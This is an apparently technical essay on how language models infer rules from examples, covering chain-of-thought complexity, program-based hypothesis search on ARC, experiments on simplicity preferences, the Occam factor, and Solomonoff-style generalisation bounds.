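If $TC^0$ might equal P, does writing really add anything? It does, for a reason that has nothing to do with depth. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) gives the relation

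$$\mathrm{TIME}(r) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(r) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(r^2 + n^2)$$

where $\mathrm{CoT}(r)$ contains the problems that a transformer can solve with $r$ written steps, $\mathrm{TIME}(r)$ contains those that an ordinary computer can solve in about $r$ steps, and the tilde ignores logarithmic factors. A single pass therefore does no more than about $n^2$ steps of ordinary computation. With $n^3$ written steps, a transformer can carry out any computation of $n^3$ steps, and some problems are known to need more than $n^2$. The open question is only whether the extra power covers tasks that are quick on an ordinary computer but have to be done in sequence.

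He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested what models lose without their written steps. In one task, small transformers had to combine up to 128 rearrangements of five objects into a single rearrangement. The transformers solved every length when they kept a written running result, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased it. Networks trained without written steps solved only short sequences, though deeper networks handled longer ones. The theory predicts this if constant-depth circuits (the class $TC^0$) can't do the task. That has to be assumed, because an ordinary computer can do the task in linear time, so a proof would also show that $TC^0$ is smaller than P, which is an open problem.

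On two sets of mathematics problems, erasing the written reasoning of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights lowered their accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Part of that loss is expected, because the erased reasoning often states the answer. None of these tasks involves finding a rule from demonstrations, but the results show that writing lets a model carry out long computations, which a long search would require.

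### Writing the rule as a program

Some of the most informative experiments on explicit search date from 2023 and 2024. Their results no longer show what current models can do, but they separate the stages of a search more clearly than most later tests. *Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) used 100 tasks from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles by Chollet. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids that follow the same rule, and the solver must produce the output for a new input grid.

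Their method had GPT-4 propose 64 rules in words and condense them into eight. GPT-4 then wrote eight Python programs for each rule. The researchers ran every program on the demonstrations and, if none passed, returned the errors to GPT-4 for up to three rounds of revision. The program that best fitted the demonstrations produced the answer.

| Method | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers directly | 17 |
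| GPT-4 states a rule in words and applies it itself | 19 |
| GPT-4 writes 64 programs without stating rules first | 23 |
| GPT-4's rules, condensed by GPT-4, then programs | 30 |
| GPT-4's rules, selected by a person, then programs | 33 |
| Rules written by people, then programs | 45 |

Stating the rule in words helped very little on its own. GPT-4 solved only 19 tasks even when it applied rules written by people, so its main weakness there was carrying out the rule rather than finding it. When Python carried out the same rules, 45 answers were correct.

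The comparison with direct answers isn't quite fair, because the search used far more computation. A program is still useful because the model can check whether it reproduces the demonstrations, whereas it can't check a direct answer to the query without knowing the correct one. Revising programs that failed this check raised the score from 24 to 30.

GPT-4 was also limited in its ability to propose rules. In 64 attempts per task, it proposed a correct rule for only 49 of the tasks. When a person picked out that rule, programs based on it solved 33 of them. A much older kind of search, which used a language designed for ARC and no language model, solved 43.

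### Good rules, badly applied

In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found the same split between proposing rules and applying them. GPT-4 suggested up to five rules at a time, an interpreter tested them on the demonstrations, and GPT-4 revised the best one, for up to three rounds. The researchers report both raw accuracy, the share of individual answers that are right, and task accuracy, the share of tasks in which the answers for all new inputs are right.

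| Tasks | Direct, raw | Rule search, raw | Direct, whole task | Rule search, whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which objects switch on a machine | 64.0% | 82.5% | 28.0% | 59.0% |
| Translating an invented language | 61.7% | 93.3% | 0.0% | 85.0% |
| Transforming lists of numbers | 65.1% | 71.2% | 39.6% | 61.2% |
| Small ARC-like grids | 33.1% | 18.7% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

When GPT-4 itself had to apply the rules it had found for the invented language, its accuracy on whole tasks fell from over 80% to almost zero. A model can evidently write a correct rule without being able to follow it reliably.

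Qiu and colleagues suggest that when raw accuracy is much higher than task accuracy, some right answers may not come from the underlying rule. That is possible, but applying the right rule unreliably would produce much the same gap. For example, a model that gets each answer right 61.7% of the time, with independent errors, would get ten in a row right less than 1% of the time.

The grids are an exception, because direct answers had the higher raw accuracy. Researchers call it induction when a learner first finds a rule and then applies it, and transduction when it goes straight from the demonstrations to the label. Qiu and colleagues think some of the grid tasks depend mainly on matching patterns, which would favour transduction. In 2024 Wen-Ding Li, Kevin Ellis and others likewise found that the two approaches solve different ARC tasks. If so, it's probably a mistake to ask which of them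 in-context learning "really" is without naming the task. (Even a direct answer to an ARC task takes many forward passes, because the model produces the grid token by token and can read the part it has already written.)

### Labelling correctly without stating the rule

In *MIRAGE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) asked models to state a rule (rule induction) and to label a new input (example inference) from the same demonstrations. The rules changed lists of single digits by adding, copying, swapping, replacing or rescaling some entries. For instance, one rule turns [A, B, C] into [B+C, B+C, C], so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. On the easiest lists, with three numbers and five demonstrations, GPT-4o stated the right rule in 41% of cases but labelled the new input correctly in 68%. For Claude 3.5 the figures were 44% and 79%.

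To check whether labels are just easier to guess, the researchers altered one of three demonstrations so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about three quarters on both tasks, from 50% to 13% at stating rules and from 66% to 15% at labelling, so its labels did depend on the demonstrations. But the control doesn't show that the two tasks are equally hard. A stated rule has to be right for every input, while a label has to be right for only one.

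A learner that weighs hypotheses can produce the same gap. Suppose three rules remain after the demonstrations, with posteriors of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. For the query, the first rule gives 12 and the other two give 10. A learner that averages over the rules will answer 10, which has a probability of 0.6. If it has to name a single rule, it will name the most probable one, which gives 12. If either of the other rules is true, the learner's answer is right but the rule it names is wrong.

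Some of the gap also seems to come from the difficulty of putting a rule into words. In another comparison, adding five solved problems to the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy at stating rules from 46% to 63%, while its labelling accuracy stayed at 76%. On lists of eight numbers, the gap was reversed, and GPT-4 stated the rule in 46% of cases but labelled correctly in 42%. These results, together with GPT-4's trouble with its own rules, show that a model's success or failure at stating a rule is weak evidence of whether it used one. Experiments that change a model's internal state, like those on task vectors, test this more directly.

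The stronger evidence in *MIRAGE* comes from changing how close the demonstrations are to the query. A demonstration counted as near if each of its numbers was within 1 of the corresponding number in the query, and as far if every number was more than 1 away. GPT-4o labelled lists of five numbers with these accuracies:

| Demonstrations | Three | Five | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 52% | 66% | 76% |
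| All near the query | 78% | 84% | 86% |
| All far from the query | 46% | 49% | 61% |

Someone who had worked out the rule would not need nearby examples. GPT-4o's success also carried over mainly to nearby inputs. When it labelled a query correctly from nearby demonstrations, it was right on over 90% of the other inputs within a distance of 1 in one setting, but on only about half of the inputs from the whole range in another.

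These results fit the similarity account better than a search for one exact rule. But simple copying can't explain the bottom row, where GPT-4o got 49% of the lists entirely right with five far demonstrations, even though no demonstration had a number close to its counterpart in the query. Many rules leave some numbers unchanged, which makes the task easier, but the model still has to work out which numbers change and how. It seems to have used something like a rule, and to have applied it more reliably to queries close to the examples.

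### When written reasoning makes induction worse

If one pass is too short for a search, one would expect written reasoning to help. For GPT-4o on the list tasks in *MIRAGE*, it depended on what the model wrote:

| Method | Stated the rule | Labelled the query |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 76% |
| Chain of thought | 50% | 57% |
| Several rules, tested on the demonstrations and revised | 66% | 79% |

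Chain of thought made GPT-4o slightly better at stating rules and much worse at labelling. A plausible reason is that the model applied the rule it had written, so a wrong rule usually led to a wrong label. That would explain why its two scores moved close together. When answering directly, it could have relied on nearby demonstrations or on several rules at once. In terms of the three-rule example, writing replaced averaging over rules with selecting one, and the selected rule was often wrong.

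Testing the rules against the demonstrations more than made up for the loss, even though GPT-4o had to apply the rules itself. So for this model, at least, the benefit came from testing the rules rather than from writing them down. Models since trained to reason at length may test their own proposed rules without being told to, and they may not show the same loss.

### Where explicit search goes wrong

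In *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran the method from *Hypothesis Search* on 100 list functions for which they had data on human learners. The method learned about as many functions as people did, and at a similar rate, while models that wrote a program directly did clearly worse. The method needed up to 257 language model calls per task.

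The 64 proposals contained a correct rule in 46.4% of trials, but the eight summaries did in only 34.5%, so condensing the list lost the correct rule in about a quarter of the trials that had one. When both the proposals and the summaries contained a correct rule, the final program gave the right answer for a new input 95.9% of the time, so proposing the right rule was clearly the bottleneck.

Yet in 37% of the trials where neither stage produced a correct rule in words, the program still labelled the new input correctly. Some of these programs may have done so by luck. Others probably computed the true rule, because the model saw the demonstrations again when it wrote and revised the code. This is another reason not to equate a model's grasp of a rule with its description of it.

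Drawing more samples has limited benefit, because the model keeps proposing the same thing. In *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024) found that on list tasks GPT-4o-mini had failed, 32 sampled programs included only about eight that behaved differently. Making the sampling more random helped up to a point, and then the quality of the programs suffered. It worked better to ask the model for a list of different concepts, such as arithmetic or counting, and then for one rule based on each. With eight rules per task, this raised average accuracy on four sets of tasks from 39.2% to 43.7%.

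In that method the model still can't use one sample to improve another. *Execution-guided within-prompt search for programming-by-example* describes a method closer to what people usually mean by search. The model proposes lines of code, a computer runs each line on the demonstrations, and the results are added to the same prompt. The model uses those results to choose its next lines and can implicitly return to earlier ones.

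A search can also take place without words or code. *Searching Latent Program Spaces* presents a network that represents each program as a point in a learned space. On a new task, the network uses gradient steps to move through this space towards a program that fits the demonstrations. Switching the search on doubled its performance on tasks unlike those in training. The programs are vectors, much as in Chollet's picture, but the designers built in the search as an explicit procedure with many steps.

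### Choosing the next demonstration

All these methods use fixed demonstrations. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) instead lets the learner ask for the output for any input it chooses. A language model writes candidate programs, and the probability it assigns to a program's text is used as that program's prior. An algorithm outside the model removes candidates that contradict the data and picks the input whose output should be most informative.

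In the running example, after 2→4, "double" has a weight of 0.5, "add two" 0.3 and "square" 0.2. If the learner asks about 0, "double" and "square" both give 0, so the answer doesn't distinguish them and provides 0.88 bits of information on average. If it asks about 5, all three rules give different results, so the answer identifies the rule and provides 1.49 bits on average.

Chan and Cotterell prove that the number of questions $T$ is limited by how plausible the true program was at the start. If its prior is $p$, at most one half, and every answer carries at least $\gamma$ bits, then

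$$T \le \left\lfloor \frac{1}{\gamma}\log_2\frac{1}{2p} \right\rfloor + 1$$

With a prior of one in a thousand and 0.8 bits per answer, twelve questions are enough. The result can still be wrong if a program with a higher prior agrees with every answer so far, since the algorithm stops as soon as one candidate has more than half the weight. (For this purpose, programs count as the same candidate if they agree on a fixed sample of inputs.)

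The algorithm was tested on 1,114 Python functions with six open models of 3 to 32 billion weights. For comparison, the same models chose their own questions and decided when to stop. The algorithm did better with five of the six. Olmo3-7B gained the most, rising from 11.3% to 33.2% with ten initial examples, while Ministral-8B fell from 26.4% to 22.6%.

The main weakness was the prior. The candidate with the most initial weight was correct far less often than that weight implied, so the search often stopped too early on a wrong program. These models can therefore supply useful hypotheses for a Bayesian search even though their priors are poorly calibrated. The models are small by current standards, and larger ones may have better priors.

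### Current ARC scores

Newer models do far better than GPT-4's 17 out of 100. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's verified scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. It scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles. On ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to discover the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them, it scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

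These scores are strong evidence that language models can find new rules from examples, but they are not evidence that a single forward pass can. A game takes many actions, and before each one the model can write down its reasoning and read what happened earlier. The difference between 70.3% and 100% also shows how much the score depends on the system around the model.

*Schema* helps show which parts of an explicit search matter. Its agent writes a program that predicts how a game will respond, tests the program against every move so far, and uses it to plan the next moves. On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, this raised Claude Fable 5's score to 99.2%, from 58.7% in an ordinary coding setup where it could also run code and keep notes. The score measures how many levels an agent completes and how few actions it needs, relative to people new to the game.

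The researchers also removed one part of the system at a time, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games that took people the most actions. The full system scored 72.9%. Replacing the program with a prose description lowered the score to 58.8%, and leaving out the tests against past moves lowered it to 62.3%. In one game without those tests, a revision improved the program's predictions for the current level but reduced the share of past moves it could reproduce from 97.7% to 65.2%, and nothing alerted the agent to the drop.

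Schema's advantage shrank when the model reasoned more. On a set of 21 text games with hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort won 11 games with a basic setup and 19 with Schema. At maximum effort, it won 19 with the basic setup and all 21 with Schema, which suggests that a model's own written reasoning can provide much of the benefit of an explicit program search.

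## Which hypotheses models prefer when examples are ambiguous

A learner whose examples fit several rules needs some way to rank those rules. Chan and Cotterell's algorithm ranked programs by the probability that a language model gave to their text, and this ranking was often badly wrong. A model that answers directly must also favour some rules over others, whether or not it represents them as rules. To measure this preference, researchers give the model demonstrations that fit two rules, then a query for which the two rules give different answers.

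If models search over programs, we would expect them to favour short ones, as Solomonoff induction does. But other kinds of learner also favour simple rules, so to tell whether a model is searching over programs, we need to know what kind of simplicity it prefers and where that preference comes from.

### The Occam factor

A Bayesian learner can prefer simple rules without an explicit penalty for complexity. Suppose it groups its rules into classes. The probability that a class $C$ gives to the demonstrations $D$ is

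$$P(D \mid C) = \sum_{h \in C} P(D \mid h)\,P(h \mid C)$$

These probabilities sum to one over all possible data sets, so a class that can fit many data sets must give most of them a low probability. The resulting advantage for the less flexible class is called the Occam factor.

Suppose each input is two bits and each label is one bit. The simple class contains two rules, "copy the first bit" and "copy the second bit". The flexible class contains all 16 possible rules. The demonstrations are 01→0, 10→1 and 11→1.

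| Class | Rules | Possible label sets for these inputs | Probability of the labels 0, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Flexible | 16 | 8 | 1/8 |

Both classes contain a rule that fits perfectly. If the learner starts by treating the classes as equally likely, the simple class has a weight of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125) = 80% after the examples. For the query 00, the simple class predicts 0 with certainty and the flexible class is split evenly, so the learner gives 0 a probability of 90%. If the labels had been 1, 1, 0, neither copying rule would have fitted, and the flexible class would have all the weight.

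The preference still depends on the prior. Because the classes have equal prior probability, "copy the first bit" has nine times the prior weight of any rule that only the flexible class contains. A learner with only the flexible class would assign 0 and 1 equal probability for the query 00.

### Choosing the simplest sufficient class

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, tested whether transformers behave this way. They trained small networks on sequences of three symbols from random Markov chains. In half the sequences, the next symbol depended only on the current one (order 1), and in the other half it depended on the last three (order 3). An order-3 chain can imitate any order-1 chain, so a network could have used order-3 statistics for every sequence.

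On new order-1 sequences, the network's predictions closely matched counts of what had followed the current symbol earlier in the prompt, while on order-3 sequences they matched counts of what had followed the last three symbols. When single-symbol counts suffice, they are also more reliable, because 300 symbols provide about 100 examples for each symbol but only about 11 for each of the 27 triples.

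For a long sequence of $T$ symbols from an alphabet of size $V$, the class of order $s$ has approximately the log probability

$$\log P(X \mid s) \approx \text{fit}_s - \frac{V^s(V-1)}{2}\log T$$

where $\text{fit}_s$ is the log probability of the sequence under the best chain of that order. With three symbols and $T = 1{,}000$, the penalty is about 21 nats for order 1 and 187 for order 3. If the data come from an order-1 chain, the two fits are almost equal and order 1 wins easily. If order 3 really does predict each symbol better by, say, 0.5 nats, it gains 500 nats over the sequence and wins despite the penalty.

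Deora and colleagues found the same preference in linear regression. In the simple class, half of the function's weights were always zero. When the prompt contained at least half as many examples as weights, but fewer examples than weights, a solution using all the weights and one restricted to the simple class both fitted the examples perfectly. The transformer's predictions were much closer to those of the restricted solution.

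However, networks trained only on the complex class did not show this preference. A network that had seen only order-3 chains did not switch to order-1 counts on order-1 sequences, and the regression networks behaved similarly. A Bayesian learner that had never seen the simple class would do the same. The result also counts against Deora and colleagues' suggestion that the preference may be inherent to transformers trained on diverse tasks, unless "diverse" means that simple tasks make up a substantial share of the training data.

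The mix of training data had an effect that the Occam factor doesn't explain. When order-1 sequences dominated training, networks had trouble learning order-3 statistics and tended to use order-1 counts instead. For an ideal learner, changing the mix from equal shares to nine to one shifts the log odds by only 2.2 nats, which is tiny compared with the evidence in a few hundred symbols. The difficulty therefore seems to come from how often the network was trained on each kind of prediction.

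### First bit or majority

Deora and colleagues also tested GPT-4, on strings of five to seven bits. In some prompts, each label equalled both the first bit and the majority of three chosen bits. When the two rules gave different answers for the query, GPT-4 mostly followed the first bit. In other prompts, the labels fitted the majority rule but not the first bit, and GPT-4's answers mostly agreed with the majority.

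This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a learner could appear to prefer the simpler rule without considering any rules. Suppose the first bit is not one of the chosen three, and a learner only counts how often each bit agrees with the label. In the ambiguous prompts, the first bit always agrees, while each of the three agrees about 75% of the time. If the learner weights each bit's vote in proportion to its correlation with the label, the first bit gets a weight of 1 and the three get 0.5 each. The first bit then outweighs a two-to-one majority, though not a unanimous one, so it decides about three quarters of the queries.

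In the second kind of prompt, the rule "output the opposite of the first bit" fits every demonstration and gives the same answer to the query as the majority rule. GPT-4 could therefore have passed this test without using the majority rule.

### Next-token training as a test of total code length

The Occam factor can also be written as the length of a code. In prequential coding, a learner predicts each item from the ones before it, and the code spends bits according to how surprising the item was:

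$$L = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} -\log_2 P(d_{i+1} \mid d_1, \dots, d_i)$$

In the two-bit example, a learner that considers only the copying rules needs one bit for the first label, which tells it which bit to copy, and none for the other two. A learner that considers all 16 rules needs one bit for each label, or three in total. These lengths match the probabilities in the table, because $2^{-1} = 1/2$ and $2^{-3} = 1/8$. Both learners can fit every label once they have seen it, but the second needs more bits because it could not predict the second and third labels in advance.

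The formula for $L$ is also the next-token loss. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025) use this in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* to argue that training rewards networks for inferring simple models from their prompts. In their account, the network's weights are the learning algorithm, and its activations after reading a prompt encode the model it has inferred. An algorithm that memorises its examples will predict the next one badly, so training discourages it. A complete code must also include a description of the learning algorithm, but training on many data sets stops the algorithm from just storing one of them.

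The researchers tested the argument by training otherwise identical networks to predict labels that were already in the prompt. On new inputs, these networks did as well as the original ones when prompts were long, but worse when prompts were short. Given 15 noisy points from a simple curve, for instance, they fitted needlessly complicated polynomials.

The argument explains why next-token training discourages overfitting, but I don't expect such training to produce a preference for short programs in general. Deora and colleagues used the same kind of loss to train networks only on order-3 chains, and those networks did not prefer order 1. A short code length means the learner predicts its training tasks well. If those tasks are mostly complicated, the best learner will expect complicated ones.

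Elmoznino and colleagues also found that trained networks can fall well short of the objective. One of their tasks was based on the game Mastermind, in which a player guesses a hidden code and learns how many digits are right. With many examples, a small network trained from scratch on them did better than a transformer given them in its prompt. They attribute this to underfitting, since the transformer has only one forward pass to fit its data. Performance also depended on the architecture, and none was best on every task.

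GPT-4 did even worse. Even with a description of the game, it predicted answers less well than a baseline that used only the frequency of each answer so far. The hidden code had eight digits from 1 to 6, so an ordinary computer could test all of the roughly 1.7 million possible codes against the examples. GPT-4, a 2023 model, had to answer immediately and evidently did nothing equivalent.

### Longer formulas are harder to learn

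*Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2024) measures simplicity by the length of a formula. Its prompts give a made-up word such as "bnik" a numerical meaning. In one example, there might be 15 apples, of which Alice has 10, so she has "bnik of the apples". After ten positive and ten negative examples, the model has to decide whether the word applies in a new case.

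The complexity of a concept was the number of operators in its shortest formula. "Less than 5" needs one operator. "Between 5 and 10" needs three, because it combines two comparisons with an "and". As the number of operators rose from one to five, average accuracy fell from 90% to 74% for Qwen2-72B and from 83% to 66% for Gemma 2 9B. The correlation between complexity and average accuracy was between −0.85 and −0.96 for the four models tested. However, each correlation was calculated from only five averages, and the result for Qwen2-72B narrowly missed statistical significance.

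These results show which concepts are easier to learn, which is not quite the same as showing which rule a model chooses when two fit the examples. One would also expect these results from a learner that copies the label of the nearest example, since it makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between "yes" and "no". "Less than 5" has one boundary and "between 5 and 10" has two, so the longer formula has more places where such a learner is likely to make mistakes.

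### Simple in which language?

"Between 5 and 10" would need only one operator in a language with a built-in "between". Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with fractions. Their language includes only nine, and some concepts would have shorter formulas if it included more.

For languages that can express every program, there is a limit to such disagreements. If $K_A(h)$ and $K_B(h)$ are the lengths of the shortest programs for a rule $h$ in languages $A$ and $B$, then

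$$K_A(h) \le K_B(h) + c$$

where $c$ is the length of a program in $A$ that interprets $B$. The constant doesn't depend on the rule, so it becomes unimportant when there is enough data. But prompts are short. If $c$ is 100 bits, a rule's prior weight can differ between the languages by a factor of up to $2^{100}$, while 20 yes-or-no labels can distinguish at most about a million ($2^{20}$) label patterns. At this scale, the choice of language can easily decide which rule wins.

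### Sentiment before punctuation

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) tested two GPT-3 models on prompts in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one case, all the reviews labelled 1 were positive film reviews and all those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews. The label a model then gave to a positive restaurant review showed whether it was following sentiment or topic.

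Both models strongly preferred sentiment to almost every alternative, including topic, length, capital letters and whether the review ended with an exclamation mark. A preference for short programs in an ordinary programming language would give the opposite result, because checking the last character takes one line of code, whereas a program that recognises sentiment from scratch would be enormous. Sentiment is simple only in a language that already contains the concept. Ebtekar and colleagues' version of Solomonoff induction allows such a language if the trained weights count as background information.

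Further training can also change the preference. When deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the original GPT-3 tended to use shallow features such as shared words, while the instruction-trained text-davinci-002 preferred to use the relation between the sentences' meanings. Neither model had a clear preference in a test on toxic comments.

Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the alternative feature. The table gives the share of answers that followed it when the two features disagreed, averaged over tasks:

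| Change to the prompt | GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words that name the feature | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An instruction to use the feature | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| An explanation after each demonstration | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Half the demonstrations contradict the other feature | 65.5% | 51.6% |

The last row is hard to reconcile with a search that rejects refuted rules. Eight of the 16 demonstrations contradicted the usual feature, and all 16 fitted the alternative. Even a learner that expected one label in ten to be wrong should have raised its odds on the alternative by a factor of $9^8$, or about 43 million. Yet text-davinci-002 followed the alternative only about half the time.

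Features varied widely around this average. Changing the labels to words for "government" and "fiction" raised text-davinci-002's use of genre from 28.7% to 95.5%. No change to the prompt raised its use of the number of shared words by more than 12.7 points. Label words and instructions seem to work mainly by pointing to a feature the model can already use easily, which is consistent with task retrieval.

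### Do newer models follow the examples?

Models have improved greatly since GPT-3, but examples can still be a weak way to change a preference. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, studied models that read both images and text. Each test image combined conflicting cues, such as a different object on each side, and the model had to choose one object. The researchers then tried to steer it towards a particular cue, either by naming the cue or by adding five examples. Gemma-4-12B chose the target cue this often:

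| Target cue | Neutral prompt | Cue named | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left object | 72.2% | 100.0% | 64.6% |
| Right object | 27.8% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Top object | 69.1% | 100.0% | 8.4% |
| Bottom object | 30.9% | 100.0% | 92.5% |
| Written word instead of the object | 6.6% | 98.7% | 39.1% |

Five examples made the model choose the bottom object over 90% of the time, even when those examples were meant to steer it towards the top one. The model could follow the rule "choose the top object" when the prompt stated it, but failed to infer it from the examples. Gavrikov and colleagues had the models answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so these results apply only to direct answers.

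Models that write out their hypotheses don't always prefer simple ones. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, gave seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o3, facts about invented categories and asked for hypotheses that explained some observations. If the observations are that various rats and squirrels are mammals, "all rodents are mammals" explains them with one hypothesis instead of two. On small sets of categories, the stronger models' hypotheses nearly always explained all the observations, but they matched the simplest explanation noticeably less often. The gap remained as the problems grew harder. Some answers just repeated the observations as hypotheses, which amounts to memorising them.

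### Program length or smoothness

A learner can also prefer simple rules because it expects similar inputs to have similar labels. Gaussian process regression, for example, predicts a number by weighting the known labels with a formula for similarity, called a kernel, which also determines how smooth the function is expected to be. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-3 models up to 49 points from random functions generated with a kernel. The models' errors were far lower than those from copying the nearest example and approached those of Gaussian process regression using that same kernel.

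With one-dimensional inputs, the models' predictions were most probable under a kernel for rough functions. The same was true of predictions from a Gaussian process that expected smooth functions, because the rough kernel allows a wider range of answers, so the test doesn't establish that the models prefer roughness. However, further training on smooth functions made the models' predictions smoother and reduced their errors, so the models' preference for rough or smooth functions also depends on training data.

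Some models that aren't trained on language also prefer simplicity. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that Chronos, a family of models that forecast series of numbers, tends to choose the simpler of two continuations, and that the largest version does so most consistently.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) test program length more directly in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They had 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion weights, predict the outputs of a class of 177,591 programs, and compared the models with a simple rule that predicts each symbol from how often it has appeared so far. By the bound that Ozelim and Zenil used, a Bayesian mixture that gives this counting rule a weight of 10% has at most 3.32 bits more total surprise than the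 rule alone.

After 24 symbols, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the counting rule, and the median model was 36.5 bits behind. Over 256 symbols, the three best models levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind, which a mixture could do if it gave the counting rule a weight between about 1 in 100 and 1 in 8,000. Other models kept falling further behind, which a mixture with a fixed weight on that rule would not do. Part of the loss came from the models giving probability to symbols the programs never print, so the test doesn't isolate how the models rank the rules that fit. The results are still good evidence that these models don't weigh programs the way Zenil and colleagues specified.

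Parity would separate the two kinds of simplicity better than most of the rules in these experiments. "Yes if the number is even" is a very short program in most languages, but neighbouring numbers always get different labels, so a learner that relies on numerical closeness should do badly. "Yes if the number is below 50" is about as short and suits both that learner and one that prefers short programs. A model that learned both rules equally fast from a prompt would show a preference for short rules that smoothness can't explain, though it might already have "even" stored as a feature. Testing less familiar rules of the same length, such as "yes if the remainder after dividing by 7 is less than 3", would help rule that out.

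## When the search would generalise to new inputs and new tasks

A preference for some rules over others helps only if the preferred rules also hold for inputs that no demonstration covers. If a model really searches over programs, we can work out in advance when it should succeed. Suppose the true rule is "square". The learner should label new inputs correctly if four conditions hold:

| Condition | How it can fail when the rule is "square" |
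|---|---|
| The rule is in the hypothesis space | The learner considers only "double" and "add two" |
| The rule has enough prior weight | The learner gives "square" a prior of one in a billion, and a few noisy labels can't make up for that |
| The demonstrations separate the rule from its rivals | The only demonstration is 2→4 |
| The model can run the rule | The learner settles on "square" but can't multiply 4,817 by itself |

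Training determines the hypothesis space and the prior, and the person who writes the prompt chooses the demonstrations. Every learner needs some prior. Rezaee (2026) explains in *The Illusion of Replacement* that without assumptions about where the data come from, no learning algorithm can outperform all others across all possible tasks.

### How many demonstrations a short rule needs

A short proof relates the length of a rule to how often it will be wrong on new inputs. It assumes that the learner has found a rule that takes $K$ bits to write down and fits all $n$ demonstrations, that the demonstrations' inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, and that the new inputs come from the same distribution.

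Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs. A bad rule gets each demonstration right with probability less than $1-\epsilon$, so it fits all $n$ with probability less than $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\epsilon n}$. There are at most $2^K$ rules of $K$ bits. The probability that any bad one fits is therefore at most $2^K e^{-\epsilon n}$. Setting this equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

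$$\text{error} \le \frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

This is the Occam bound. Twenty bits is roughly enough to specify one of the million three-step chains that can be built from 100 basic operations. For a 20-bit rule and $\delta = 0.05$, the numerator is 13.9 + 3.0 = 16.9, so the bound on the error falls below 10% at about 169 demonstrations. With ten demonstrations the bound is 1.69, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

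Prompts with ten demonstrations often still work. The bound covers the worst case, in which a million rules are equally plausible and the bad ones are wrong on barely more than 10% of inputs. Suppose instead that the labels are yes or no and that any two rules disagree on half of all inputs. Each demonstration then eliminates about half of the remaining wrong rules. If the learner starts with a million rules, about a thousand wrong ones survive ten demonstrations. A prior that suits the task can make many further demonstrations unnecessary. If the prior is concentrated on 16 rules and the true one is among them, the expected number of wrong survivors is 15/1,024, so ten demonstrations leave only the right rule at least 98.5% of the time.

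The bound covers only inputs from the distribution that supplied the demonstrations. "Double" and "double below 100, otherwise give zero" both fit any set of doubled numbers under 100. The bound applies equally to both, but if the true rule is "double", the second rule is wrong on every input of 100 or more. To choose between them, the learner needs either a demonstration in that range or a prior that favours the shorter rule.

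### What approximation does to Solomonoff's guarantee

Solomonoff's limit on the ideal predictor's total squared error, $K(\mu)\ln 2$ for a source $\mu$, doesn't require independent inputs. The proof uses the fact that the ideal predictor is a mixture $\xi$ that includes $\mu$ with a weight $w$ of at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so $\xi(x) \ge w\,\mu(x)$ for every sequence $x$. The predictor's total surprise can therefore exceed that of $\mu$ by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, which is at most $K(\mu)$. The total squared error is at most $\ln 2$ times the expected excess.

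The guarantee covers some shifts in the inputs. A source that produces small numbers and then large ones is still a single source, though its program is slightly longer because it has to describe the switch. The ideal predictor may get the first few large numbers wrong, but it can't keep getting them wrong indefinitely. However, the bound limits only the total error, so a learner with a perfect record can still fail on the first unfamiliar query.

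A trained network only approximates $\xi$. In October 2026, Li and Teng showed how much the guarantee weakens as a result. Let $\eta$ be the network's average extra loss over a whole sequence, in bits, compared with the ideal. On a source with prior weight $w$, the total squared error $S$ satisfies

$$S \le \frac{e\ln 2}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

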